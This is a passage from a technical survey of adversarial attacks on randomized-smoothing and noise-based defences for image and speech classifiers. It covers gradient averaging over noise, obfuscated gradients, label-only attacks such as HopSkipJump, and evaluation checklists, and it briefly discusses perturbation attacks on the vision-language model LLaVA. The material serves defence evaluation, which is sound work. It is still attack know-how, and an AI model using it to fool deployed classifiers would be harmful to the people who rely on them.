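The attacker adds up the noise samples themselves, weighting each by F, the network's score for the correct label. The sum points towards the region where the network is right, so the attacker moves the input in the opposite direction. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient without back-propagation. It also works if F is replaced by 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so an attacker could use it to attack the labels directly.

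Its drawback is variance. When the label is correct, one term in the average has a length of about √d/σ, where d is the number of pixel values. A smoothness bound proved by Salman and colleagues implies that the true gradient is much shorter, at most 0.4/σ. Suppose that f is right for half the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and that the true gradient is as long as the bound allows. The error in one term is still about 98 times as long as the true gradient. Averaging 128 samples gives a cosine of only 0.11 with the true gradient. Reaching 0.71 takes about 9,600 samples, or about 470,000 for a 224 × 224 colour picture. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, this attack was much weaker than the plug-in version, and they also suspect that variance is the reason.

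### Reusing the noise or redrawing it

The loop above draws new noise at every step, as Cohen and colleagues did in their attack. Salman and colleagues instead draw m samples once and reuse them at every step, which they say helps stabilise the attack. PGD then climbs the same function throughout.

The disadvantage of reusing the same noise is that the errors no longer cancel between steps. Suppose r = 3, m = 1 and the true gradient stays roughly constant over 20 steps. If the attacker redraws the noise at each step, the total movement has a cosine of 0.83 with the true direction, because 20 steps with one sample average the noise about as well as one step with 20. If the attacker reuses the same sample, the cosine stays at 0.32. With 128 samples per step, the choice matters much less because each step already has a cosine of 0.97.

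Reusing a few noise samples can also make the attack overfit. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 adjustable values, enough to exploit peculiarities of a handful of noise patterns. The attack then succeeds on those patterns but fails on the defender's. Evaluations should therefore use noise samples that were not used to build the attack.

For their 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 rendered views at each step. Because rendering takes a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of the views in the next step, leaving at least eight new ones each time. Drawing Gaussian noise takes almost no computation compared with a pass through the network, so an attacker on smoothing has no such reason to reuse it.

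### Attack samples and votes on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which use 110-layer networks and noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They ran 20 steps of PGD with 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 attack samples. For each attack length they reported the highest accuracy among the classifiers, so the results assume a defender who knows the attack length and picks the best noise level for it. As a baseline, they ran ordinary PGD on the base classifier f, without noise, and tested the resulting images on the smoothed classifier.

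With one noise sample (m = 1), SmoothAdv did worse than plain PGD, which ignores the noise. This is probably because SmoothAdv fitted its attack to one noisy copy of the image, while the gradient at the clean image, which contains no particular noise pattern, was a better guide to the average. Testing a one-vote defence using SmoothAdv with m = 1 can therefore give a higher accuracy than testing it with plain PGD, even though the attack looks more sophisticated.

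Averaging the gradient over more noise samples made the attack stronger and brought the measured accuracy closer to the certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples.

Their other results show that the 128-sample attack brought the old classifiers' accuracy close to their certified accuracy. They trained new classifiers on SmoothAdv examples, whose certified accuracy was higher than the old classifiers' accuracy under this attack. For perturbations of length 0.5, the new classifiers had a certified accuracy of 58% and the old ones 43%, so the old ones' accuracy under attack must have been between the two. At length 1.0, it was between 22% and 38%. An attack that left the old classifiers at 70% or 80% accuracy would have made them look far more robust than they were.

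The levelling-off at 128 means that sampling error was no longer the main limitation. The attack may still have missed the worst perturbation, because PGD can stop at a local maximum, run out of steps, or be weakened by the mismatch between probabilities and labels.

Salman and colleagues also varied the number of noise samples in training, from one to eight, and classifiers trained with more tended to have higher certified accuracy. Even with one sample and two attack steps, which make the attack too weak for testing a defence, SmoothAdv training gave better certificates overall than training on ordinary PGD examples against f.

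In a separate experiment, Salman and colleagues kept the attack at 128 samples and varied n, the number of votes the defender used in PREDICT. Measured accuracy rose with n because PREDICT abstained less often, and the experiment counted abstentions as failures. The attacked images don't depend on n, so the rise isn't evidence that extra votes make the attack harder.

For example, suppose that after an attack, the classifier gives 60% of an image's noisy copies the correct label and the rest the same wrong label. At a failure rate of 0.001, PREDICT returns the correct label about 9% of the time with 100 votes and over 99% of the time with 1,000. A bare one-vote classifier, which can't abstain, is right 60% of the time on the same image. The curve for PREDICT therefore doesn't show how accurate a bare majority vote would be with few votes.

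### Why an attack with 1,000 samples was weak

Cohen and colleagues had already attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 to see how far beyond the certified radius its predictions would hold. They took 20 steps of length 0.1 and averaged gradients over 1,000 new noise samples at each step, or 20,000 gradients per image. Salman and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as ineffective.

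Sampling error is an unlikely cause. Even if the noise in one gradient were ten times the signal, averaging 1,000 samples would give a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true gradient. Both groups point to the objective instead. Cohen and colleagues maximised the average log-loss, but acknowledge that the attacker needs some wrong label to become at least as likely as the correct one.

The explanation is plausible, but comparing the two attacks doesn't prove it, because one was on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. The certified radius can also be far smaller than the true robust radius, so an attack may fail just outside the certified radius because no successful perturbation exists there. A fair test would run both objectives on the same classifier with the same samples and steps.

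Evaluations of other random defences usually use far fewer samples. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as typical. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) averaged 16 gradients against Gaussian smoothing of audio. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 after seeing no significant gain from more, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) used 5 because 10 added little and took much longer. In *DRIFT* (2025), however, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by another 6 percentage points under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A number that is enough for one defence may therefore be too small for another, so an evaluator has to keep raising m on the defence in question until its accuracy stops falling.

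An attack that averages gradients over the noise can still be weak for other reasons. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested a defence based on random image transformations. The defence kept 71% accuracy under a standard EOT attack, but 6% when the attack used a different loss function and optimiser.

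## Why fresh noise does not stop an adaptive gradient attack

A defender who draws new noise for every answer keeps one thing from even a white-box attacker: the draw itself. Guo and colleagues, whose 2018 defence altered images at random before classifying them, thought this mattered a great deal. They could not break the defence with the weights in hand, and called the attacker's lack of access to the randomness "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". In the same year *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, reduced that defence to 0% accuracy without seeing any draw in advance. The argument behind the attack has four steps:

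1. The attacker knows the noise distribution and can sample from it.
2. Averaging gradients over the samples gives a direction in which the true class's probability falls.
3. That probability depends only on the altered image and the noise distribution, so it is the same for every later draw.
4. Keeping the draw secret therefore protects little.

Step 3 is the most certain, while the other steps hold only under certain conditions. If a perturbation cuts the true class's probability from 97% to 20%, each vote is right 20% of the time, even with newly drawn noise.

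### Hidden noise levels and limited computation

Step 1 could fail if the defender hid σ. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model. For smoothing, the training method usually reveals σ, because f works best when the training noise matches the inference noise.

An attacker who has the weights but not σ can estimate σ by submitting one borderline image many times, counting the labels, and running the same image through their own copy of f at several noise levels until the counts agree. Or they can skip the estimate and average gradients over a range of noise levels wide enough to include the right one. Changing σ at random from answer to answer doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker can sample from a mixture of noise levels too.

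Random preprocessing does hinder an attacker who knows little about it and can submit only a few queries, according to Gao, Shumailov and colleagues in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They add that an attacker can still work out the preprocessing from a model's answers, unless the defender keeps changing the distribution.

Limited computation is less of an obstacle to the attacker than it seems. Xie and colleagues (2018), whose defence randomly resized and padded each image, called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". Under their own strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of patterns, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled new patterns at each step and reduced this to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only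 if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

They also object to any limit on the attacker's computation, arguing that making a defence ten times slower to attack does not make it more robust. That is right for someone who wants to get one picture past a filter and can wait ten seconds. But someone who has to alter a million pictures pays for every gradient, and averaging 128 gradients per step instead of using one multiplies the bill by 128, so noise may deter that person on cost alone.

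An attacker might not even need to sample. *May the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for how Gaussian noise spreads through a network's layers, and says that attackers could use the formula's gradient against defences that add noise at inference. But the formula is a rough approximation. It treats every layer's output as Gaussian and ignores how the weights change the variance, although a layer with large weights amplifies noise.

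### A linear base classifier

When f is linear, we can check the whole argument exactly. Suppose f chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x + b, where w has length 1. The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the boundary.

The score w · x + b has the same gradient, w, at every point. The loss gradients at the noisy copies therefore all point in the same direction, straight at the boundary, and differ only in length. Averaging them doesn't change that direction, so the attacker needs only one noise sample.

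The best perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the image straight towards the boundary. A noisy copy still gets the right label if margin − ‖δ‖ + w · η is positive, taking w to point away from the boundary. Since w · η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ,

P( one vote is right ) = Φ( (margin − ‖δ‖)/σ )

For an image with a margin of 0.5, this gives:

| Attack length | f without noise | One vote, σ = 0.25 | One vote, σ = 0.5 |
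|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 98% | 84% |
| 0.25 | right | 84% | 69% |
| 0.5 | on the boundary | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 16% | 31% |
| 1.0 | wrong | 2% | 16% |

Smoothing does not move the boundary, because the noise is symmetric and more than half of the noisy copies stay on the image's own side. So g makes exactly the same mistakes as f. A single vote is sometimes right for an image beyond the boundary, but only because noise moves some copies back across it. In the same way, a single vote is sometimes wrong for an image that has not crossed the boundary, and a test that used only long perturbations would miss these errors.

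If f is linear, knowing the noise draw in advance wouldn't help the attacker. The boundary lies in the same direction from every noisy copy, so they would choose the same perturbation anyway.

### When different draws have different weaknesses

Neural networks aren't linear, so the best perturbation against one noisy copy may do little to another. An attacker who sees the draw first can always do at least as well as one who commits beforehand. How much better depends on how much f's weaknesses at different draws overlap, so step 4 is a claim about a particular network and can't be settled by argument.

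Liu and Wei make this point about defences that clean images with a diffusion model. They describe EOT as a transfer attack, which is an attack built against one model and used on another, because it optimises against the average over all draws while the defence uses a single draw. In their tests, averaging raised what they call the cross-configuration correlation only from 0.08 to 0.17, which they consider far from optimal.

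The averaged direction isn't the best one against the particular noise drawn, but an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the draw can do no better than the one with the lowest average accuracy. EOT searches for that perturbation, though it doesn't always find it. The low correlation is therefore evidence that keeping the draw secret gives these purifiers some protection. It doesn't show that averaging is the wrong attack, or that plain Gaussian noise gives the same protection.

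### Obfuscated gradients

Many random defences looked strong because the attacks used to test them were flawed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients for defences designed so that the attacker's gradients are not useful. They distinguish shattered gradients, which don't exist or are numerically wrong; exploding or vanishing gradients, which arise in very deep computations; and stochastic gradients, which depend on random choices made at inference. In the stochastic case, a good attack direction may exist, but an attack that uses only one random draw estimates it badly.

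"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. One of the six was stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random in each layer. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten samples at each, cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

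By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a new defence included some adaptive attack, but the attacks were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or weakened thirteen published defences, several of which were randomised. The closest to a one-vote classifier was ME-Net, which discards a random set of pixels, fills in the gaps and classifies the result once. All the tests below used CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

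| ME-Net | One gradient per step | Forty gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The original evaluation of ME-Net restarted the attack many times from different points, but restarts don't help much if every step follows a noisy gradient. The 32% is also below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst cases.

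They then removed ME-Net's random preprocessing and attacked the network alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of ME-Net's remaining 15% accuracy therefore seems to come from training on damaged images, and at most five percentage points from the randomness at inference.

Another of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends the input with 15 randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging ineffective perturbations doesn't produce an effective one. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, choosing new images each time, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

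Averaging gradients over the noise is not always enough to defeat a randomised defence. *The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the network's scores shift too much. The paper reports that the detector caught most attacks made using PGD with EOT, because PGD produces images on which the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the attacked image to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. That cut the detection rate to between 10% and 17%, and adding EOT to the new objective cut it to zero.

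### The same defences without averaging

These results made EOT the standard tool against random defences, but they didn't show that the averaging was necessary. Gao and colleagues tested this by rerunning five of the published attacks with one sample per step, changing only settings such as the number and size of steps.

| Defence | Steps × samples, with averaging | Success | Steps, one sample each | Success |
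|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations (Guo) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

None of the new attacks computed more gradients than the old ones. The last two took more steps, while the first three took the same number or fewer, although the attack on Guo's defence needed steps a hundredth of the size.

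The fourth defence in the table behaves like a random one but, unlike the other four, is not random. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump when the input changes slightly. The attackers added their own noise to average across these jumps.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to the averaging across steps when each step uses new randomness. They got the same result with a defence that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks using 50 gradients in total succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images, whether they took ten steps with five samples each or fifty steps with one. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, both succeeded on 99%.

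A failed attack with m = 1 doesn't show that a defence is robust, but an evaluator can't assume that such attacks always fail. ME-Net, which is not among the five, kept 35% accuracy after 200 single-sample steps, but only 15% when each step averaged forty samples. The averaged attack used forty times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether 8,000 single-sample steps would have done as well.

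### Smoothed ImageNet classifiers

Gaussian smoothing with large σ is harder for a single-sample attack. Gao and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues on 1,000 pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a target label for each picture. At σ = 0.25, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, averaging gave better results for the same number of gradients:

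| 1,000 gradients at σ = 0.5 | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps of 1 sample | 34.8% |
| 100 steps of 10 samples | 40.3% |

The linear example suggests why σ matters. If the noise is small, f is nearly linear over the region containing the noisy copies, so their gradients are mostly similar. Larger noise spreads the copies over regions where f curves differently, so one copy's gradient predicts the others less well.

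The 40.3% success rate counts only attacks in which the target label, one of 1,000, won a majority vote over 500 noisy copies. A picture given a different wrong label counted as a failure, so the defence did not necessarily hold in the other 60% of cases. The figures are for n = 500 and don't give the accuracy of a one-vote classifier. They do show that keeping the noise draw secret, together with σ = 0.5, lowers a crude attacker's success rate, and that an attacker with the same budget can recover part of the loss by averaging gradients.

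### Robustness and invariance to the noise

Training on noise teaches a network to give the same answer with and without it. Gao and colleagues call this invariance and argue that it works against the defence. If the network were invariant on every image, including attacked ones, adding noise would not change any of its labels.

The proof of the trade-off uses a model with a single input value, x. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and x is Gaussian with mean equal to its class label and standard deviation 1. Without a defence, the best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may shift x by up to ε, and the defender adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The mean represents the systematic shift that real preprocessing often causes.

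Before retraining, the classifier still splits the classes at 0, which is now the wrong place. Retraining moves the split to 1. Taking a majority over very many votes then removes the remaining noise and gives back the original classifier. Their formulas give the following values for σ = 1 and ε = 0.5:

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
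| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained, one vote | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, very many votes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noisy classifier without retraining ranks first, although it ranks last in the column before. The noise has already caused errors on inputs near the boundary before the attack begins, and those are the inputs the attack would have broken. This supports their conclusion that the apparent robustness results from errors the defence introduces.

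Ordinary Gaussian smoothing uses noise with mean 0, so the split never has to move and the second row no longer applies. The one-vote row still applies, but its effect reverses under stronger attacks. At ε = 1.5, the classifier without noise is right 31% of the time and one noisy vote is right 36% of the time, because randomness pulls accuracy back towards one half once an attack has made most answers wrong.

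They also tested the trade-off on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took a network with 96.9% accuracy, added Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.5, and attacked it before and after fine-tuning it on noisy images. At σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked on the original network but worked much more often on the fine-tuned one. The effect was stronger for BaRT, a defence that applies several random image transformations in sequence. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded nearly every time.

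The untargeted tests count only images that the defended network classified correctly before the attack, so they give the same kind of ratio as the last column of the table. The targeted tests count every image that did not already get the target label, including misclassified ones. Neither result is a reason to skip noise training. A network that fails on noisy images makes few correct classifications for an attack to change, and if a network's output hardly depends on the image, it is hard to produce a target label by changing the image.

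The trade-off does not contradict the certificate. An image gets a large certified radius when nearly all its noisy copies get the same label, but under the trade-off, such agreement removes the benefit of noise. Both can be true because the robustness comes from training. If an attack lies within the radius, and f gives the attacked image the same label as most of its noisy copies, then f is right without any noise.

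### What the attack cannot remove

Even perfect gradient averaging can't push one-vote accuracy on an image below the proven bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The linear classifier reaches this bound exactly, and other classifiers may stay above it. A network that keeps p_A high under heavy noise therefore has some robustness that a better optimiser can't remove.

The guaranteed probability is low at the perturbation budgets that most attack papers use. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, where the guarantee is only 12% for p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5. On a 224 × 224 picture, the length can reach 12.2, or 24 times σ, where the guarantee is practically zero. Any robustness at those sizes has to be shown by experiment.

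Olivier and Raj's speech-recognition experiment is unusually informative because it tested noise training, one noisy pass and sixteen noisy passes separately. They used the DeepSpeech2 network with σ = 0.02 and 100 recordings. The attack took 50 PGD steps and averaged 16 gradients per step whenever the defence was random. The figures are word error rates, so lower is better. The decibel values measure how much louder the recording is than the perturbation, and they fall from left to right as the attacks get stronger.

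| Version | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no noise at inference | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise training, no noise at inference | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| Noise training, one noisy pass | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% |
| Noise training, sixteen noisy passes | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% |

Noise training alone accounts for much of the improvement. One noisy pass then lowers the error rate under attack by another 11 to 23 percentage points, but raises the error rate without an attack by six points. Combining sixteen passes by a word-by-word vote reverses most of that six-point rise, but gives almost no further improvement under attack.

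This is better evidence for a single noisy pass than most defences have, but it may still overstate how much the noise protects. Averaging 16 gradients instead of using one raised the sixteen-pass error rate at 35 dB from 29% to 34%. Olivier and Raj did not try more than 16, so we don't know whether averaging more would have raised it further.

### Recent tests on vision-language models

Adding noise is an obvious defence for systems that answer questions about images, since it takes little computation and retraining them takes a great deal. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested it on LLaVA, a language model that processes images through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Without noise, their strongest attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced LLaVA's average accuracy on visual questions from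 55% to zero. Its captioning score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 100 to 1.

They then added uniform or Gaussian noise at inference and let the attack average its loss over several noisy copies, drawn from a range that covered the defender's noise. LLaVA recovered to about the level of models with adversarially trained image encoders. But they say the gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know what happens at inference. An attacker who has the weights and averages over the noise would normally count as adaptive, so the warning suggests that they don't consider their own averaged attack the strongest.

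Their explanation is that attacked images have fragile features. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of the clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. However, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that PGD images are more stable than clean ones under small noise and break only under larger noise. In both cases, the fragility is a property of the particular perturbations tested, and an attacker who includes the larger noise in the optimisation is searching for perturbations without it.

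Other recent tests leave the noise out of the attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) follows what it calls the standard white-box setting for such defences, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence and optimises against plain CLIP. *SmoothGuard* (2025) takes a majority over ten noisy runs with σ = 0.1, and tests this defence with one adversarial image made in advance. Tramèr and colleagues regard tests with an unaware attacker as a sanity check, because such an attacker isn't hard to defend against.

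Even then, the noise reduces accuracy. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) reverses the usual roles. People alter their own photographs so that a model refuses to analyse them, and whoever wants the analysis adds noise to undo the alteration. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 cut the refusal rate from over 90% to nearly zero, but also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%.

### Checks for a few-sample defence

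A test of smoothing with few votes should include at least the following:

1. Report n, σ, the norm and the budget, and say whether the noise is fresh for each answer. A result for 500 votes is not a result for one.

2. Put the noise inside the attack and redraw it at every step. Average the gradients within each step, not the finished perturbations.

3. Raise m until accuracy stops falling, then do the same with the number of steps, and try several step sizes. In *DRIFT*, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 but by about 19 at 8/255, so a value of m that is enough for small perturbations may be too low for large ones.

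4. Try more than one objective, because an attack with plenty of samples may still be maximising the wrong loss.

5. Score the finished images on noise that the attack never used. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recommends saving them and classifying each one many times, because a single draw gives an unreliable estimate. For one random defence this took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation. For a one-vote system, the figure to report is the average share of correct answers over those draws. *Stochastic Security* instead asks evaluators to judge the classifier obtained by averaging over the noise, which is appropriate for many votes but describes a different system from one that votes once.

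6. Attack f directly, with the noise switched off. Its accuracy shows how much of the robustness comes from training. Then run the same attacked images through the noisy defence: if they do more damage than the averaged attack, the averaged attack is too weak.

7. Look for the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list. Something is wrong with a gradient attack if a single step beats many steps, if an attack without gradients beats it, or if random search finds errors that it misses. A larger budget should lower accuracy, and an unlimited one should bring it to zero.

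## Attackers who see only the model's answers

An attacker without the model's weights has to work from the returned labels. Most attacks of this kind assume that the same image always gets the same label, but a classifier that uses only a few noisy votes can change its label from one query to the next. Noise at inference can therefore hinder this attacker far more than one with gradients, and the effect grows as the number of votes falls.

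### Finding the boundary from labels

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a label-only attack that many later papers use as a standard test. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different from the original x, and brings it closer to x while keeping the label wrong. Each round has three steps:

1. Search for the boundary. Submit the midpoint between the wrong image and x. If its label is wrong, it replaces the wrong image. If its label is right, it replaces x as the other end of the search. Repeat until the two ends almost meet, at a point x_b where the label changes.
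2. Estimate the boundary's direction. Add many small random vectors to x_b, one at a time, and submit the results. Multiply each vector by +1 if the label is wrong and by −1 if it is right, then average them. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
3. Move x_b a step in that direction and return to step 1.

With the attack's usual stopping rule, a binary search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

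### Where random answers disturb the attack

The binary search is the weak point, because each answer discards half of the remaining line and the search never returns to it. If 5% of the answers are wrong at random, an 18-query search has only a 40% chance of getting every answer right. An early mistake can leave the attacker far from the boundary. Step 2 then fails too, because all the images near that point get the same label.

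Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the effect in *PopSkipJump* by replacing some of a classifier's answers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random wrong labels. With 5% of the labels replaced, the median perturbation that HopSkipJump found was nearly four times as long as without noise, and with 10% it was six times as long.

A few-vote classifier's answers are random mainly near the boundary. If f is linear, a single vote is wrong more than 5% of the time within 1.64σ of the boundary. For a majority of 100 votes, that distance shrinks to about 0.2σ, and for 10,000 votes to about 0.02σ. Extra votes therefore give the attacker a sharper boundary to search for.

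The direction estimate is less fragile, because random errors partly cancel in an average. How many extra queries it needs depends on the attacker's own noise. Suppose the attacker has found the boundary of a linear f, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each coordinate. A formula that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive for the accuracy of the estimate then implies that one-vote answers multiply the number of queries needed by

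1 + σ²/β²

If the attacker's noise and the defender's are equally large, the attacker needs twice as many queries. If the defender's is ten times as large, the attacker needs 101 times as many. For a 224 × 224 picture at distance 10 from the original, HopSkipJump normally uses vectors with a length of about 0.00007, whereas the defender's noise at σ = 0.05 has a length of about 19. The attacker therefore has to use much larger vectors, which give a less accurate direction where the boundary curves.

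In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found the same threshold in practice. Directions estimated with and without smoothing agreed very well as long as the attacker's noise was larger than the defender's and the starting point was on the boundary, but the disturbed binary search often missed the boundary.

### Fewer votes against three attacks

Because an altered image may fool a random classifier only some of the time, Maho and colleagues define an adversarial example by a probability. An image x_a is adversarial at level P_a if

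P( the n-vote classifier's label for x_a differs from g(x) ) ≥ P_a

At a level of one half, the nearest adversarial example lies on the boundary of g. At a stricter level it lies further out, and the theorem behind the certificate gives a minimum for the extra distance. At a level of 80%, this minimum is 0.84σ for one vote and about 0.1σ for a hundred. For σ = 0.05, these minimums are 0.04 and 0.005, both small compared with the usual ℓ2 budgets on ImageNet.

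Maho and colleagues attacked 200 random ImageNet pictures. They smoothed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with noise at σ = 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, or σ = 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also tested a version trained on noise at σ = 0.25, which lost about 12%. They allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries and measured robustness by the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations it found.

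The three attacks tested were HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS. SurFree does not estimate a gradient direction, but it relies on the decision boundary being smooth. RayS uses binary search only to shorten a perturbation and can make progress without it.

All three attacks needed larger perturbations when the defender used fewer votes. RayS was affected least, as one would expect if fewer votes hinder the attacks by disrupting the binary search. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because every noisy version of the point it had estimated to be on the boundary got the same label.

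The larger σ reduced accuracy without making the network much harder to attack. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was no more accurate or robust than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, and against RayS it was less robust than ResNet-50 with no defence.

A certificate needs almost the opposite settings, a large σ and many votes, to reach a large radius. Against a label-only attacker, the protection comes from unpredictable answers near the boundary. A little noise is enough to make those answers unpredictable, and extra votes remove that unpredictability.

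To save computation, Maho and colleagues accepted an image as adversarial once a share P_a of its n votes was wrong. When P_a is above one half, this test is stricter than their definition for large n, and can be too lenient for very small n, where one or two unlucky votes may be enough to pass it. Both errors would make using few votes look worse, so they don't explain the result.

The perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but this doesn't show that the classifier is robust at those distances, because none of the three attacks accounts for randomness in the classifier's answers. PopSkipJump, an attack that does, had appeared the year before.

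### Noise too small to affect accuracy much

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, classify a single noisy copy of each image, using noise with σ = 0.01 or less. At σ = 0.01, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary image, but in their CIFAR-10 attacks, where the queries gather near the decision boundary, it changed the label on 19% to 39% of queries.

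The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 250 ImageNet pictures, with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 5. Sign-OPT and GeoDA are two other label-only attacks.

| Attack | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

The attacker's obvious response is to submit each image several times and take the most common label. This rebuilds the many-vote classifier that the defender chose not to run, but each vote takes a query. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 89% of the time after 10,000 queries.

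| Total queries | Each image submitted once | Each image submitted repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times) |

They conclude that repetition is a poor strategy when the query budget is limited. Their figures support this up to about 50,000 queries. Beyond that, repetition works better by a growing margin, and its success rate was still rising when the experiment stopped.

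Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that earlier work of this kind overestimates the protection small noise gives, because it doesn't consider an attacker who responds with larger noise. Most of their tests use attackers who see the model's scores as well as its label. They prove that an upper bound on the number of queries such an attacker needs grows with the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's, the same ratio as in the linear example above. When both noises had a standard deviation of 0.01, one score-based attack on CIFAR-10 almost always succeeded.

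The attacker can't increase their noise indefinitely. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the same attack's failure rate from 5% to 23%, because the larger steps gave worse estimates. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network on noisy images, so that the defender can raise σ to 0.05 with a smaller loss of accuracy.

They also tested averaging over repeated queries at σ = 0.02, with a fixed total of 10,000 queries. This made one attack on ImageNet slightly less effective but helped the Square attack considerably. Averaging ten answers cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. A score carries more information than a label, so attackers who see scores may benefit from repetition sooner.

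A later variant adds the noise inside the network. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the variant resists both score-based and label-only attacks with little loss of accuracy and no adversarial training.

### Attacks built for random answers

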